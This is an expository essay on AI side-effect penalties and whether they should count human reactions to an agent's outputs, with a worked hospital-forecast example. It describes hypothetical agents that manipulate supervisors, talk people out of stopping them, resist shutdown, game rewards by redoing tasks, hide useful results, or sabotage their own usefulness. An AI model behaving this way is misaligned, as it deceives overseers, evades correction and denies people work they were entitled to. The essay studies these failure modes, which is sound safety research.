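# Should an AI's side-effect penalty count what people do in response to its outputs?

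## How a side-effect penalty works and where people enter it

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's score in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. Researchers also call it an impact measure or an impact regulariser. It applies to agents that choose their actions to raise a numerical score. In the usual toy example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. The shortest path runs through the vase, so if the score depends only on arriving quickly, the robot breaks it. If the penalty for breaking the vase is large enough, the robot goes around it.

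Nobody in that room reads anything the robot writes, but in most real uses somebody does, and much of the agent's effect comes from people acting on what they read. If the penalty counts what those people do, the agent does best by being useless or by keeping people from acting. But leaving their actions out lets the agent have large effects without being penalized, by getting people to carry them out.

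### Why penalise change at all

The case for a side-effect penalty starts from how hard it is to write down a goal completely. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) write that a designer has to specify both what the agent should do and what it should not do. Specifying what to do is often quick, but the list of things not to do has no obvious end. They relate this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

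Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give more serious examples than the vase. An AI could meet the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the internet, or the goal "cure this person's cancer" by killing the patient, since that also destroys the cancer cells. A designer can add a clause against killing people, then one against imprisoning them, then one about lost happiness or liberty. The list has to keep growing as the AI becomes more powerful, because a more powerful AI can do more kinds of damage that nobody thought to forbid. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose penalising large changes of any kind. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would then make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone.

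*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) offers a reason to treat change as a proxy for harm. It splits the reward the designer has in mind into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task is. Designers think hard about the task, so their omissions are mostly in the second part. People have also already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to make things worse than better. Penalising change therefore roughly approximates the missing part of the reward.

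A side-effect penalty is coarse enough to discourage good side effects. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job should use it, but the penalty would push it not to. Victoria Krakovna, who led much of the work on these penalties at DeepMind, defended the approach on the podcast AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment". She argued that human values are complicated, but a rough rule about what people don't want may be easier to capture. In the same interview, she granted that a useful measure of impact probably cannot be neutral about human values. This matters for whether the penalty should count people's reactions, because telling welcome reactions from unwelcome ones seems to be the kind of value judgement that the penalty was supposed to spare the designer.

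### The formula

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's score as

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score (paperclips made, spam caught), R is the size of the agent's impact, and the penalty weight μ sets how much impact matters relative to the task. In this proposal, u should have an upper limit that the agent can get close to without extreme effort, and R should have no upper limit. Otherwise an agent could accept an enormous penalty for an even larger task score.

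Everything difficult is inside R. One of their several proposals is to choose a huge number of varied facts about the world, millions or billions of them, and ask how far the AI's being switched on shifts the probabilities of their values:

R = max |P(V given that the AI is on) − P(V given that the AI is off)|

V stands for one complete set of values for all the chosen facts, and the maximum runs over all such sets. The sample facts include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. No single one is important, but the hope is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing at least some of them. Closing prices result from a very large number of human decisions, so R has included human behaviour from the start. The formula does not distinguish a price that the AI moved by trading from one that moved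 because traders had read the AI's forecast.

Setting μ is also difficult. The obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be very narrow. The designer might lower the weight in a million small steps while the AI still does nothing, and the next step might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

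Most later penalties fit a more general template, which Lindner and colleagues set out (with λ where this account has μ):

score = specified reward − μ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the world to which the actual world is compared, and d is some measure of the distance between the two. The designer chooses the baseline, the distance measure and the weight. In its simplest version, *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) counts the situations that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. Breaking a vase, for example, rules out every future in which that vase is intact. Other methods measure attainable utility, meaning how well the agent could achieve various goals from its current situation. For the question of whether to count people's responses, the baseline matters more than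 the distance measure, because the baseline determines whose actions show up as a difference between the two worlds.

### Two ways of doing nothing

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, or if nobody had switched it on. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate this with an AI that is turned on by a signal sent down a wire through an unstable gas. The signal almost always gets through, but very occasionally the gas blocks it. The worlds in which it is blocked form the baseline.

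The stepwise inaction baseline makes the comparison afresh at each step, between taking the next action and doing nothing from that point on.

An example from Krakovna and colleagues shows how the two differ. An agent has to go to the store and must open the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase.

The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left, where the door stays shut and the vase stays whole. If the agent leaves the door open on its way out, it is penalized for the broken vase, so it shuts the door behind it to avoid the penalty.

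Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized when it opens the door, because opening the door and then doing nothing leads to a broken vase, while doing nothing at all does not. One step later, the door is already open, so doing nothing also leads to a broken vase. Leaving the door open therefore adds no penalty and closing it doesn't cancel the earlier one, so the agent goes to the store with the door open and the vase breaks.

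Krakovna and colleagues recommend the plain inaction baseline, but it has a problem of its own. Suppose the task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise carry it over the edge. In the inaction baseline, the vase breaks. Under some distance measures, the agent therefore has an incentive to collect its reward for lifting the vase off the belt and then put it back, because that brings the world closer to the one in which it did nothing. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory, because undoing is desirable in the door example but not in the belt example. Both remain in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for instance, uses the stepwise version because it does not penalize the agent several times for a single action and does not penalize doing nothing.

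Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explained in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the baseline stands for what happens by default and serves to filter out effects the agent did not cause. Neither baseline is a standard of good conduct, and the default can be awful. If the agent is driving a car on a highway, "do nothing from here on" probably means a crash. A designer can include a "no action" button in a toy environment, but elsewhere it is unclear what doing nothing consists of, as Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP.

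### Acts, reactions and reactions to silence

What people do while an agent is at work can stand in three different relations to it, and baselines treat them very differently.

Some changes that people make have nothing to do with the agent. In the Sushi case, from Krakovna and colleagues, a person is eating sushi and would eat it whether or not anyone had deployed the agent. The agent could be a household robot folding laundry while its owner eats in the kitchen. Eating sushi is irreversible, so if the penalty compares the present with the world as it was when the robot started, before the sushi was eaten, the robot improves its score by taking the plate away. This is called interference, which means that the agent departs from the default course of action for some purpose other than its task.

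Krakovna and colleagues simulated the case on a small grid, with the sushi on a conveyor belt moving toward a hungry human and a reward of 50 for the agent if it reached a goal elsewhere. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three kinds of penalty they tried led the agent to push the sushi off the belt. The third did not, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices. With either inaction baseline, the agent let the human eat the sushi under all three kinds of penalty, because the human also eats it in the comparison world and so the eating does not add to the penalty.

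A penalty with an inaction baseline counts human reactions to the agent's output in full unless somebody redesigns it not to. Suppose the laundry robot remarks that the owner's sushi smells off, and the owner throws it away. In the comparison world, the robot says nothing and the owner eats the sushi. The penalty includes this difference, even though the owner, not the robot, discarded the sushi.

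Sometimes people's reactions are the purpose of the task. *Low impact*, an article from the online reference work Arbital, describes a hypothetical AI told to paint all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, and presumably whoever gave the order wanted them to. If an AI cures cancer, patients will notice they are well, hospital incomes will fall, and the world's population will be larger than it would otherwise have been. All of these are differences from the baseline, but few people would want an agent to prevent them.

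A designer who wants to leave reactions out can change the comparison. Turner (2018), in *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, observes that people react to what the agent does. In one of the comparisons he tries, the agent does nothing in the imagined world, but the person behaves as if she had watched the agent carry out its plan. Her reactions then occur on both sides of the comparison and cancel, as the sushi did.

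A penalty can also leave out people's reactions by accident. In the bare stepwise version, a delayed effect is already part of the default by the time it occurs. Vika gives the example of a vase dropped from a high-rise. When it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent isn't penalized for breaking it. The standard repair is to simulate the future at each step, with and without the action, and compare the results. Because people take time to react, a penalty without that look-ahead would miss most of what they do after reading a message, possibly without its designer intending it.

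The remaining group consists of reactions to the agent's silence. People who have built an expensive AI will react if it does nothing, so the baseline is not simply a world in which life goes on without it. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that the builders would probably just try turning it on again. A comment under Turner's post adds that they might well conclude the design was a failure and try a different one, in which case the "no impact" world contains some other AI with effects of its own. *Low impact* describes an especially awkward version, credited to Armstrong, in which two AIs share a job and if either fails to act, the other does all of it. Because either AI's silence alone would have changed almost nothing, each counts its own impact as nearly zero, while the pair together may have a very large one.

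Armstrong and Levinstein suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is on, and its running alone changes nothing outside. Boxes are normally used to stop an AI from acting. Reactions to the AI's silence raise the problem of how to define doing nothing, which would remain even if everyone agreed on how to treat reactions to its output.

The dispute is only about people's reactions to the agent's output. In this report, "human reaction" means something a person does because of that output and would not have done in the baseline.

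### A hospital forecast

It helps to have one example with numbers in it. All the numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

A hospital uses an AI to forecast how many patients will need care next month, and scores it on accuracy, u. The forecast's direct effect, D, is some computing time, a file on a server and a message in a few inboxes. Its effect through people, H, is everything staff do in response that they would not otherwise have done, such as changing rosters, opening a ward or moving operations to another week. The AI has five options.

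| Option | Accuracy score u | Direct effect D | Effect of human reactions H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague forecast | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain accurate forecast | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Accurate forecast with a note discouraging staff from using it | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Accurate forecast, plus persuading the hospital to restrict admissions so that demand becomes predictable | 12 | 1 | 200 |

The hospital presumably bought the system for the plain accurate forecast. With the discouraging note, the forecast is the same and equally accurate, but staff mostly ignore what they read. The last option gains two points of accuracy because the hospital turns patients away until its numbers are steady, which makes them easier to forecast. Its direct effect is the same as the plain forecast's, because in both cases the AI only sends text.

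The agent's score is

score = u − μ(D + wH)

The new symbol w, the reaction weight, is the fraction of human reactions that the penalty counts. If w = 1, the penalty counts them all, and the formula is Armstrong and Levinstein's with R = D + H. If w = 0, it counts none, so R = D. A designer could also choose a value between 0 and 1.

The example is simpler than a real hospital. It sets H to zero when the AI stays silent, which assumes that nobody responds to a missing forecast by calling the supplier or finding last year's spreadsheet. It also assumes that D and H can be told apart and added up. And because the AI makes a single choice at the start, the inaction baseline and the stepwise baseline (with look-ahead) are the same world, so the designer's choice between them makes no difference.

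H measures how much people do, regardless of how much good it does, and this feature of the table is not a simplification. Twenty units of sensible rostering would add the same penalty as twenty units of panic. Lindner and colleagues make a similar criticism of penalizing a chemical plant by the mass of waste it releases, because the controller may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. Changing μ does not fix this, because μ multiplies the poison and the oxygen by the same factor. In the hospital, μ and w likewise apply equally to the 20 units of staff getting ready for patients and the 200 units of staff turning them away.

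## What goes wrong when reactions are counted

Setting w to 1 in the hospital formula makes the penalty count everything staff do because of the forecast. A good reason to count these reactions is that patients are no better off if an AI persuades a hospital to turn them away than if it locks the doors itself. But counting them also gives the agent a reason to make its answers useless, or to keep people from acting on them.

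### Why a useful answer costs more

One argument against counting reactions is that it makes an agent useless. People ask for an answer because it may change what they do. If it does, the result differs from the baseline and the penalty grows. An agent that minimizes the penalty will therefore favor answers that change little, which are mostly answers people don't need.

Some useful answers don't change what people do. Someone may ask about the moons of Jupiter out of curiosity, and a forecast may only confirm a hospital's existing roster. These exceptions don't help the designer much, because a hospital pays for forecasts to catch the months when its roster is wrong. If the agent can tell which months those are, it can avoid the penalty by answering plainly when the roster is right, since nobody will change anything, and vaguely when the roster is wrong.

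A worse answer can also incur a larger penalty than a better one, since a false alarm may set off more activity than a correct forecast would. The penalty counts changes in either direction, so it rises even when a forecast spares staff a pointless reorganisation that they would have gone through with in the baseline. Still, it seems right that if people use answers sensibly, an answer about something important will usually change more than one about something trivial, and an answer that everybody ignores will change almost nothing.

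A commenter under Turner's 2018 post on clinginess described an AI told to develop a cure for cancer with as few side effects as possible. The AI finds the cure but keeps it secret, because people would use it if they knew about it, and that would be a side effect. The commenter added that the designer can't just stop counting side effects once the task is done, because the AI could then prepare a "time bomb" that goes off after the deadline. Turner agreed that the AI might withhold the cure, but expected less benign failures to be more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, had described one in which the AI cures cancer but also tracks the world's annual number of deaths and takes offsetting action to keep that number where it would have been.

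Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna on AXRP (2021), raised a milder possibility, in which the agent delivers a cure that technically satisfies the task but nobody can use. To rule this out, the task score would have to include the benefits people want from a cure, such as patients living longer and doing things with the extra years. Krakovna agreed that these benefits are difficult to specify in full and can be hard to separate from side effects. She suggested resetting the baseline when the agent finishes the task, but called the idea "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer.

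Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, examined three leading penalties and argued that none of them can tell a good large effect from a bad one. All three therefore block every large effect that the task score does not explicitly encourage, and a designer can't list all the good effects in advance. Schimpf and Fluri offered arguments but no experiments, and they were mostly thinking of an AI that must do something drastic to stop a more dangerous AI. Their point applies just as well to the hospital. The good effects of a forecast are decisions that the staff have not yet made, so nobody can write them into the score beforehand.

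Armstrong and Levinstein went further and suggested that any visible action might have too large an impact. People might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had acted, and the discussion might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. An AI that could foresee this would expect a large penalty for doing anything at all. No penalty weight would then be safe, because the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact. This worry applies much better to the first powerful AI than to a forecasting tool installed by its hundredth hospital. Armstrong and Levinstein responded by giving the AI an output channel, a designated route through which its message may affect the world without being penalized.

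An agent's penalty for acting also depends on how well it can predict people. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of this, and Alice wins. They think this should not count as a high impact, since many minor things could have swung such a close election, so they look for a measure that counts only changes someone could have predicted in advance. Under that measure, an AI that finds the voter unpredictable avoids the penalty, but one that understands the voter well does not. In Filan's version, the voter would prefer biscuits but would have eaten apricots if the AI had not existed. Filan expects the existing penalties to make the AI serve apricots, which keeps the election as it would have been but gives the voter the worse breakfast. Filan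 is not sure this is the wrong result, because an AI that could tip many close decisions would have a great deal of influence.

Lindner and colleagues point out that a side-effect penalty pushes an agent more strongly towards inaction as the agent gets better at predicting the detailed consequences of its actions. Making the agent worse at prediction is an unattractive fix, because it also needs those predictions to avoid harmful side effects. They add that the penalty can discourage a rare action that the world reacts strongly to, such as firing a weapon, without much loss, but it stops the agent from working normally if its everyday actions provoke strong reactions. This is a problem for a forecasting system, whose everyday action is sending people text that they are supposed to respond to.

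One partial remedy is to measure the world more coarsely. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop, which should look at totals instead of modelling every customer. In the hospital, a coarse measure would leave out which nurses swap shifts with each other, but it would still include the opening of a new ward.

### What people would have done otherwise

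All of this assumes there is a fact about what people would have done without the answer, but that fact can be a probability. Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities instead of two particular histories. Lindner and colleagues consider this a promising direction, because in a chaotic world any two histories will differ for many reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose a manager would have opened an extra ward with probability 0.4 anyway, and the forecast raises that to 0.9. The penalty can then count the difference of 0.5. A more convincing forecast would raise the probability further and increase the penalty, so the argument still holds.

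Averaging has its own problem, which Krakovna described on AXRP. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and eats some sushi. The agent shouldn't take the sushi away if the person comes, or destroy it if nobody does, but a baseline that averages the two cases gives the wrong comparison in both. Krakovna suggested fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the chance events in a simulation, so that the person either comes in both of the worlds being compared or stays away in both. She said it was unclear how this could extend to the real world, and a hospital manager has no such seed to fix.

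A more serious difficulty is that the people in the baseline may restart the AI or try another design. Suppose the hospital staff would respond to a missing forecast by restarting the system, which would then give them the plain forecast. The staff then act on a plain forecast in the baseline too, so the agent receives no penalty when they act on the one it provides. The note discouraging them from using the forecast now incurs a large penalty, because it leads them to do 2 units of work instead of 20. With this baseline, the penalty favours the useful answer.

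It could also favour almost anything else. The restarted system is a copy of the agent, so what it would do depends on what the agent would do, which depends on the baseline. Turner noticed this in a reply to a comment, writing that sufficiently similar agents would each simulate doing nothing, being modified and rebooted, and then running the same simulation again. Turner could not see where the process would end.

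In the hospital example, it can end in several places. We set μ at 1 and measure each penalty by subtracting the effects of one option from those of another.

- If the copy would give the plain forecast, the agent scores best by giving the plain forecast.
- If the copy would add the discouraging note, the agent scores best by adding it.
- If the copy would persuade the hospital to restrict admissions, patients get turned away in the baseline too, and the agent scores best by restricting admissions.

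Each of these is consistent with itself, and nothing in the formula picks one out.

Armstrong proposed a way to stop people from spoiling the baseline. The signal that switches on the AI has to pass through two gates, one after the other. The first gate blocks the signal 1% of the time. The second blocks it with a much smaller probability, ε, and the AI takes as its baseline the world in which the second gate blocks the signal. People can see that the AI has not started, but they can't see which gate was responsible. The signal reaches the second gate only 99% of the time, so

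P(first gate blocked it, given that the AI did not start) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε

If ε is one in a million, people who find the AI switched off should be about 99.99% confident that the first gate was responsible. In the baseline world they are mistaken, but Armstrong only needs them to behave as they would after an ordinary failure, which they do.

The construction deals with two reactions that Armstrong wanted to avoid. People who thought they had witnessed a one-in-a-million event might conclude that their whole model of the world was wrong and do something wild. Or they might be embarrassed and switch the AI on again. A failure that happens 1% of the time is common enough that people would not be very surprised by it and could prepare for it. The hospital could commit in advance to going without a forecast that month and using last year's figures. The AI can know exactly how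 the gates work, because only the people have to be ignorant about them. Armstrong excluded cases in which blocking the second gate would be extremely dangerous in itself.

The hospital would have to mean what it promised, since an AI that predicts people well would also predict a broken promise. The gates also only cover starting the AI up. Computing a stepwise baseline requires predicting what people would do if a running system suddenly stopped producing outputs, which they would probably notice. Even if everything works, the staff in the baseline use last year's figures, so anything the actual staff do differently because of the forecast counts against the agent. By making the baseline definite, Armstrong's gates restore the argument that the agent will be useless.

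### Steering people back to the baseline

An agent can also leave its answer unchanged and influence the people who read it. Yudkowsky gave an extreme example, in which an AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if the AI had heard its task and then done nothing. Turner, who analysed the problem formally, calls an agent clingy if it prevents other people's effects as well as its own.

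Something similar happened in an experiment that involved no people. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) trained agents to build or remove patterns on a grid. Some grids also contained yellow patterns that kept changing at random. When training included a simple side-effect penalty, the agents did more damage to the yellow patterns, because destroying newly generated ones brought the grid closer to its initial state. An inaction baseline would have removed this incentive, as it did in the Sushi case, but it does not remove the incentive to prevent human reactions.

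Filan's test case Pink Car adapts the example of the AI that paints cars pink. After the system paints a car, a person will notice the new colour and post about it online, which changes many computers and minds in ways that are hard to reverse. The system could prevent this by tricking the person into not noticing the colour. Filan thinks it should obviously leave the person alone. But if the penalty compares the world with one in which nobody ever switched the system on, the trick brings the world closer to that baseline. The system then has the same reason to trick the person as it has to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

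A stepwise baseline partly helps here. Once the car is pink, the owner will notice it if the system does nothing, so from then on the trick counts as an additional change. But the system also has to choose how to paint the car, and if one method makes the owner less likely to notice, a stepwise penalty that looks ahead will favour that method. The same applies to the discouraging note in the hospital, because the agent sends it in the same message as the forecast. The stepwise baseline therefore removes the incentive to interfere with people after the answer has gone out, but doesn't stop the agent from building the interference into the answer.

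In Supervisor Manipulation, another of Filan's cases, a system receives one task a day from its supervisor. One evening it works out that the next day's task will probably change the world radically, for example by bringing on a new ice age. It can wait for the order or manipulate the supervisor into asking for something harmless, such as setting the table for lunch.

Filan thinks there may be a case for manipulation if a company has sold copies of the system to many people who should not be trusted with changes on that scale. But if the supervisor represents an agreement among everyone affected to alter the climate, the system should not interfere. Filan believed that all the published penalties would fail this test if implemented in the default way.

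A commenter objected that most penalties with a stepwise baseline should pass the test. The commenter argued that by the time the system realises the order is coming, the supervisor will give it whether or not the system acts, so the order is already part of the baseline. Filan replied that the baseline might include the order but would not include carrying it out, because an inactive system ignores its orders. The system would therefore expect a large penalty tomorrow and would have a reason to prevent the order tonight.

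Filan then withdrew this reply. Stepwise penalties often compare doing nothing from now on with taking one action and doing nothing after that. In both cases the system is inactive tomorrow, so there is no ice age to prevent.

The withdrawal is right about that kind of penalty, but only because the penalty simulates a system that stops after one action. Lindner and colleagues criticise this feature because an agent considering a jump, for example, can't take into account how it will land. They recommend looking for alternatives, such as simulating what the agent would go on to do. The simulated system would then carry out tomorrow's order, and Filan's original reply would be correct.

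A system that adds up its scores over several days has a further reason to manipulate the supervisor. Its expected score from the ice age task is zero, because the penalty makes that task not worth doing, but it can score something by setting the table. It therefore has an incentive to get the order to set the table, even if tonight's penalty doesn't count the ice age order against it. The commenter had partly allowed for this, granting that such systems would still consider how people would react when choosing among future plans.

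Cases like these are easy to get wrong. Filan said on AXRP that while preparing for the interview, he found he had been "totally wrong" about one of his own examples because he had missed something in a definition. He and Krakovna agreed that running code is more reliable than reasoning about what an agent would do. But a simulation with a realistic supervisor is hard to write.

The commenter who imagined the secret cure also saw that steering could be a safety problem. Suppose an AI predicts that its behaviour will alarm people so much that they take drastic action to stop it. An AI that people can correct should let them. But if the penalty counts human reactions, drastic action would add a lot to it, so an AI trying to keep its penalty low has a reason to talk them out of it.

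### Whether controlling people is too large an effect

In a comment under Turner's post, Krakovna doubted that counting reactions would lead an agent to hold people in stasis, because doing so "is also quite a large effect". The penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence on people, which would be good.

This is a strong reply to the more extreme examples. Steering people lowers the penalty only if it changes the world less than the reactions it prevents would. An AI that locked up the hospital's staff to stop them from changing the roster would prevent 20 units of reaction, but nobody would be treating the patients, so the difference from the baseline would be far larger than 20. When people in the baseline are going about their ordinary lives, an agent that controls them by force will usually increase its penalty.

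However, the reply depends on what the baseline contains. A later comment in the same discussion considered an AI that deflects an asteroid. If the AI had done nothing, the asteroid would have hit and ended all human activity. Everything the survivors do afterwards is therefore a difference from the baseline, and the AI has an incentive to offset it, because the world would be closer to the baseline with the survivors in stasis than with them free.

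Yudkowsky's example of the edited programmers avoids Krakovna's reply in a different way. The AI edits the programmers so that they behave exactly as they would have in the baseline. The editing is a large effect, as Krakovna says, if the penalty measures the state of their brains, but it might add little to the penalty if only people's behavior is measured.

Krakovna still saw a danger. In a remark that Filan added to the AXRP interview on her behalf, she warned that if researchers don't remove the incentive to interfere, an agent might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and to stop people from eliminating options.

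Her reply is weakest when a tiny change to the world is enough to steer people's reactions. In the hospital example, a sentence at the bottom of the forecast saying that the figures are preliminary and that staff should not plan around them prevents 18 of the 20 units of reaction. It does this without confining or altering anyone, and many real forecasts carry a similar warning for good reasons.

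### The hospital forecast when every reaction counts

With w = 1, the five options have the following scores.

| Option | Score | Score at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 |
| Vague forecast | 3 − 2μ | 1 |
| Plain accurate forecast | 10 − 21μ | −11 |
| Accurate forecast with a discouraging note | 10 − 3μ | 7 |
| Accurate forecast, plus restricted admissions | 12 − 201μ | −189 |

The penalty rightly gives the last option, restricting admissions, by far the worst score. But the plain forecast, which the hospital wanted, scores worse than silence, and the accurate forecast with a note telling staff not to use it scores best.

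Carefully tuning μ to a value below 1 might be enough if the agent's only way to reduce reactions were to give a worse forecast. With the discouraging note left out, the plain forecast beats the vague one when 10 − 21μ is greater than 3 − 2μ, which means when μ is below 7/19, or about 0.37. It beats restricting admissions when μ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. The top of this range is more than thirty times the bottom, so a designer who lowered the weight gradually would have a good chance of finding it. Krakovna reported on AXRP that her team had found a similarly usable range in a small grid world where an agent had to move a box without getting it stuck in a corner, although she did not know whether this would hold in more complex environments.

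When the discouraging note is available again, tuning the weight μ can't make the agent send the plain forecast. The note leaves accuracy and the direct effect unchanged but reduces the reactions from 20 to 2, so the forecast with the note beats the plain forecast by 18μ. The agent stays silent when μ is above 10/3, sends the forecast with the note when μ is between 1/99 and 10/3, and persuades the hospital to restrict admissions when μ is below 1/99.

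The example also shows when Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about publicity would matter. Suppose that any forecast makes the news, and that this adds N units of reaction to every option except silence. The discouraging note now beats silence only if μ is below 10/(3 + N). The threshold between the note and restricting admissions stays at 1/99, because N is the same for both. When N reaches 987, 10/(3 + N) also equals 1/99, and no value of μ makes the agent choose the note. A designer who gradually lowered μ would see the agent go straight from doing nothing to turning patients away. But 987 units is nearly fifty times the staff's total response to the plain forecast, so for an ordinary hospital tool, publicity is a much smaller problem than the note.

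A designer who knew about the note could deduct points for it. At μ = 1, a deduction of more than 18 points would make the plain forecast score higher than the one with the note. The vague forecast and silence would still score higher than the plain forecast, so the designer would have to lower μ as well. The agent could also get the same effect by sending the forecast late on a Friday, putting the important number in an appendix, or using a file format that the rostering software can't open. The forecast would be just as accurate in each case, and the designer would have to think of a separate deduction for each.

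### Rewarding people's use of the answer

Perhaps the designer was wrong to score the forecast on accuracy alone. The hospital wants a forecast its staff will use, so the score could include a bonus when they use it.

This works in the table. If the agent receives a 25-point bonus when staff plan around the forecast, and μ stays at 1, the plain forecast now scores 14. The discouraging note still scores 7, since staff mostly ignore a forecast that comes with it, and restricting admissions scores −164 even with the bonus. The agent therefore sends the plain forecast, as the hospital wanted.

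However, the agent now has a reason to make sure people use what it sends. Suppose staff would use a plain forecast only half the time. When they do, the agent gains 25 points and loses 20 for their reactions, so the forecast is worth 11.5 on average. If the agent could guarantee that staff used the forecast by exaggerating the urgency, it would score 14. It would therefore exaggerate as long as the exaggeration itself added less than 2.5 units of effect.

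A smaller bonus reverses the problem. If the bonus for use is 15 points, each use lowers the agent's score by 5 points, so the agent does better when staff ignore the forecast. The agent is indifferent only if the bonus equals the penalty for the reactions. That amount would change every month, and the designer would have to know it before the staff reacted.

The designer could instead make the bonus proportional to the reactions, with b points for each unit of H. The score is then

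score = u − μD − (μ − b)H

This is the original formula with a different reaction weight, w = 1 − b/μ. If b is less than μ, the agent still has a reason to discourage staff from reacting. If they are equal, the penalty doesn't count reactions. If b is greater than μ, the agent scores higher the more people react, whatever they are doing. With μ = 1 and b = 1.5, the plain forecast scores 19 and restricting admissions scores 111.

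Krakovna has made a related proposal for the vase on the conveyor belt, which is to reward the agent for as long as the vase remains intact instead of once for taking it off the belt. The agent then loses reward if it puts the vase back. She thinks the designer should use the task score to specify which results of the task should last, although she acknowledges that this means more work.

The first version of Krakovna's conveyor belt environment rewarded the wrong event, so the agent earned its reward by repeatedly putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again. She fixed this by changing the layout so that the agent couldn't catch up with the vase a second time. Similarly, a forecasting agent that earned a bonus each time staff changed their plans could collect bonuses by constantly revising its forecasts.

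Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, and all of them apply to the hospital. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore the harm that comes with that work, such as staff following an outdated forecast. Second, many tasks are never finished. The hospital, for example, needs a new forecast every month. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after completing its task has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down. If the rewards depend on staff using its forecasts, it also has a reason to prevent the hospital from switching suppliers.

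## What goes wrong when reactions are not counted

If the side-effect penalty doesn't count what people do in response to an agent's outputs, the agent has no reason to hide a cure, write vaguely or tell hospital staff to ignore a forecast. But the penalty also doesn't discourage it from persuading people to do damage.

In the 2018 post on clinginess, Turner tried to leave out people's reactions while still penalizing a machine for everything it does itself. To show why that line is hard to draw, Turner asked when someone can say they did not start a small forest fire in California. A person could light the fire, deliberately persuade somebody else to light it, incite them without meaning to, set off a chain of events that convinces them to do it, or cause the fire through a butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance grows into a large change. Turner suspected that, taken literally, these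 cases don't differ much in responsibility, because in each one the fire happens only if the person acts. But a machine that accepted responsibility for all five would have a reason to take precautions against everyone whose behavior it might affect. Turner proposed treating people as players in a game who make their own choices, instead of as objects that the machine sets in motion.

### A human, a machine and a vase

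The game has two players, a machine M and a human H, whom Turner names Hugh Mann. Hugh can stand for one person or for everyone else in the world. On each turn, both players choose an action, and both can see the other's earlier actions. Either can always do nothing. The set effects(Hugh, M) contains all the immediate and long-term effects that follow when Hugh behaves as he normally would and M carries out its plan.

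Turner assumes that M can identify every agent in its surroundings, which Turner thought would be hard to do reliably but saw no way to avoid. Turner also assumes that M has a good way of dividing the world into objects and listing the changes to them, and that it perfectly predicts both Hugh's choices and the consequences of its own. Turner wanted to find out what a machine without practical limits should do before considering machines that have them.

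The simplest game lasts one turn. Turner illustrates it with a drawing of a hand hovering over two buttons, one of which razes a city for a thousandth of a point of utility, while the other is labelled "Don't". M should pay for whatever happens only because it acted:

penalized effects = effects(Hugh, M) − effects(Hugh, M does nothing)

The minus sign removes from the first set every effect that also appears in the second. This is the inaction baseline again, and it works well here because Hugh has no later turn in which to respond to M.

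In the second game, the players take many turns, but the available actions and their effects never change. Suppose M presses a button that turns on a lamp, and Hugh sees the light and presses another button that starts a fan. The first formula charges M for the lamp and the fan. Turner's objection is that Hugh has a right to change his mind in response to what M does, and that M shouldn't pay when he does so. The new comparison therefore lets Hugh behave as if he had watched M carry out its plan, although M actually does nothing:

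penalized effects = effects(Hugh as he is, M) − effects(Hugh as if he had seen M act, M does nothing)

The fan now runs on both sides and drops out, so M pays only for the lamp.

This works because Hugh could press the fan button whether or not M had done anything. In the third game, which Turner calls the realistic one, one player's action can make new actions possible for the other. M pushes a vase to the left, which puts it within Hugh's reach, and Hugh decides to break it. The second formula compares this with a case where Hugh tries to break the vase but M never moved it. Hugh can't reach it there, so the vase survives, and the formula penalizes M for Hugh's decision.

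Turner therefore compares each step of M's plan with stopping just before that step. If M:t means that M follows its plan for t steps and then does nothing, step t contributes

effects(Hugh, M:t) − effects(Hugh, M:t−1)

and M pays for everything that turns up in any of these differences.

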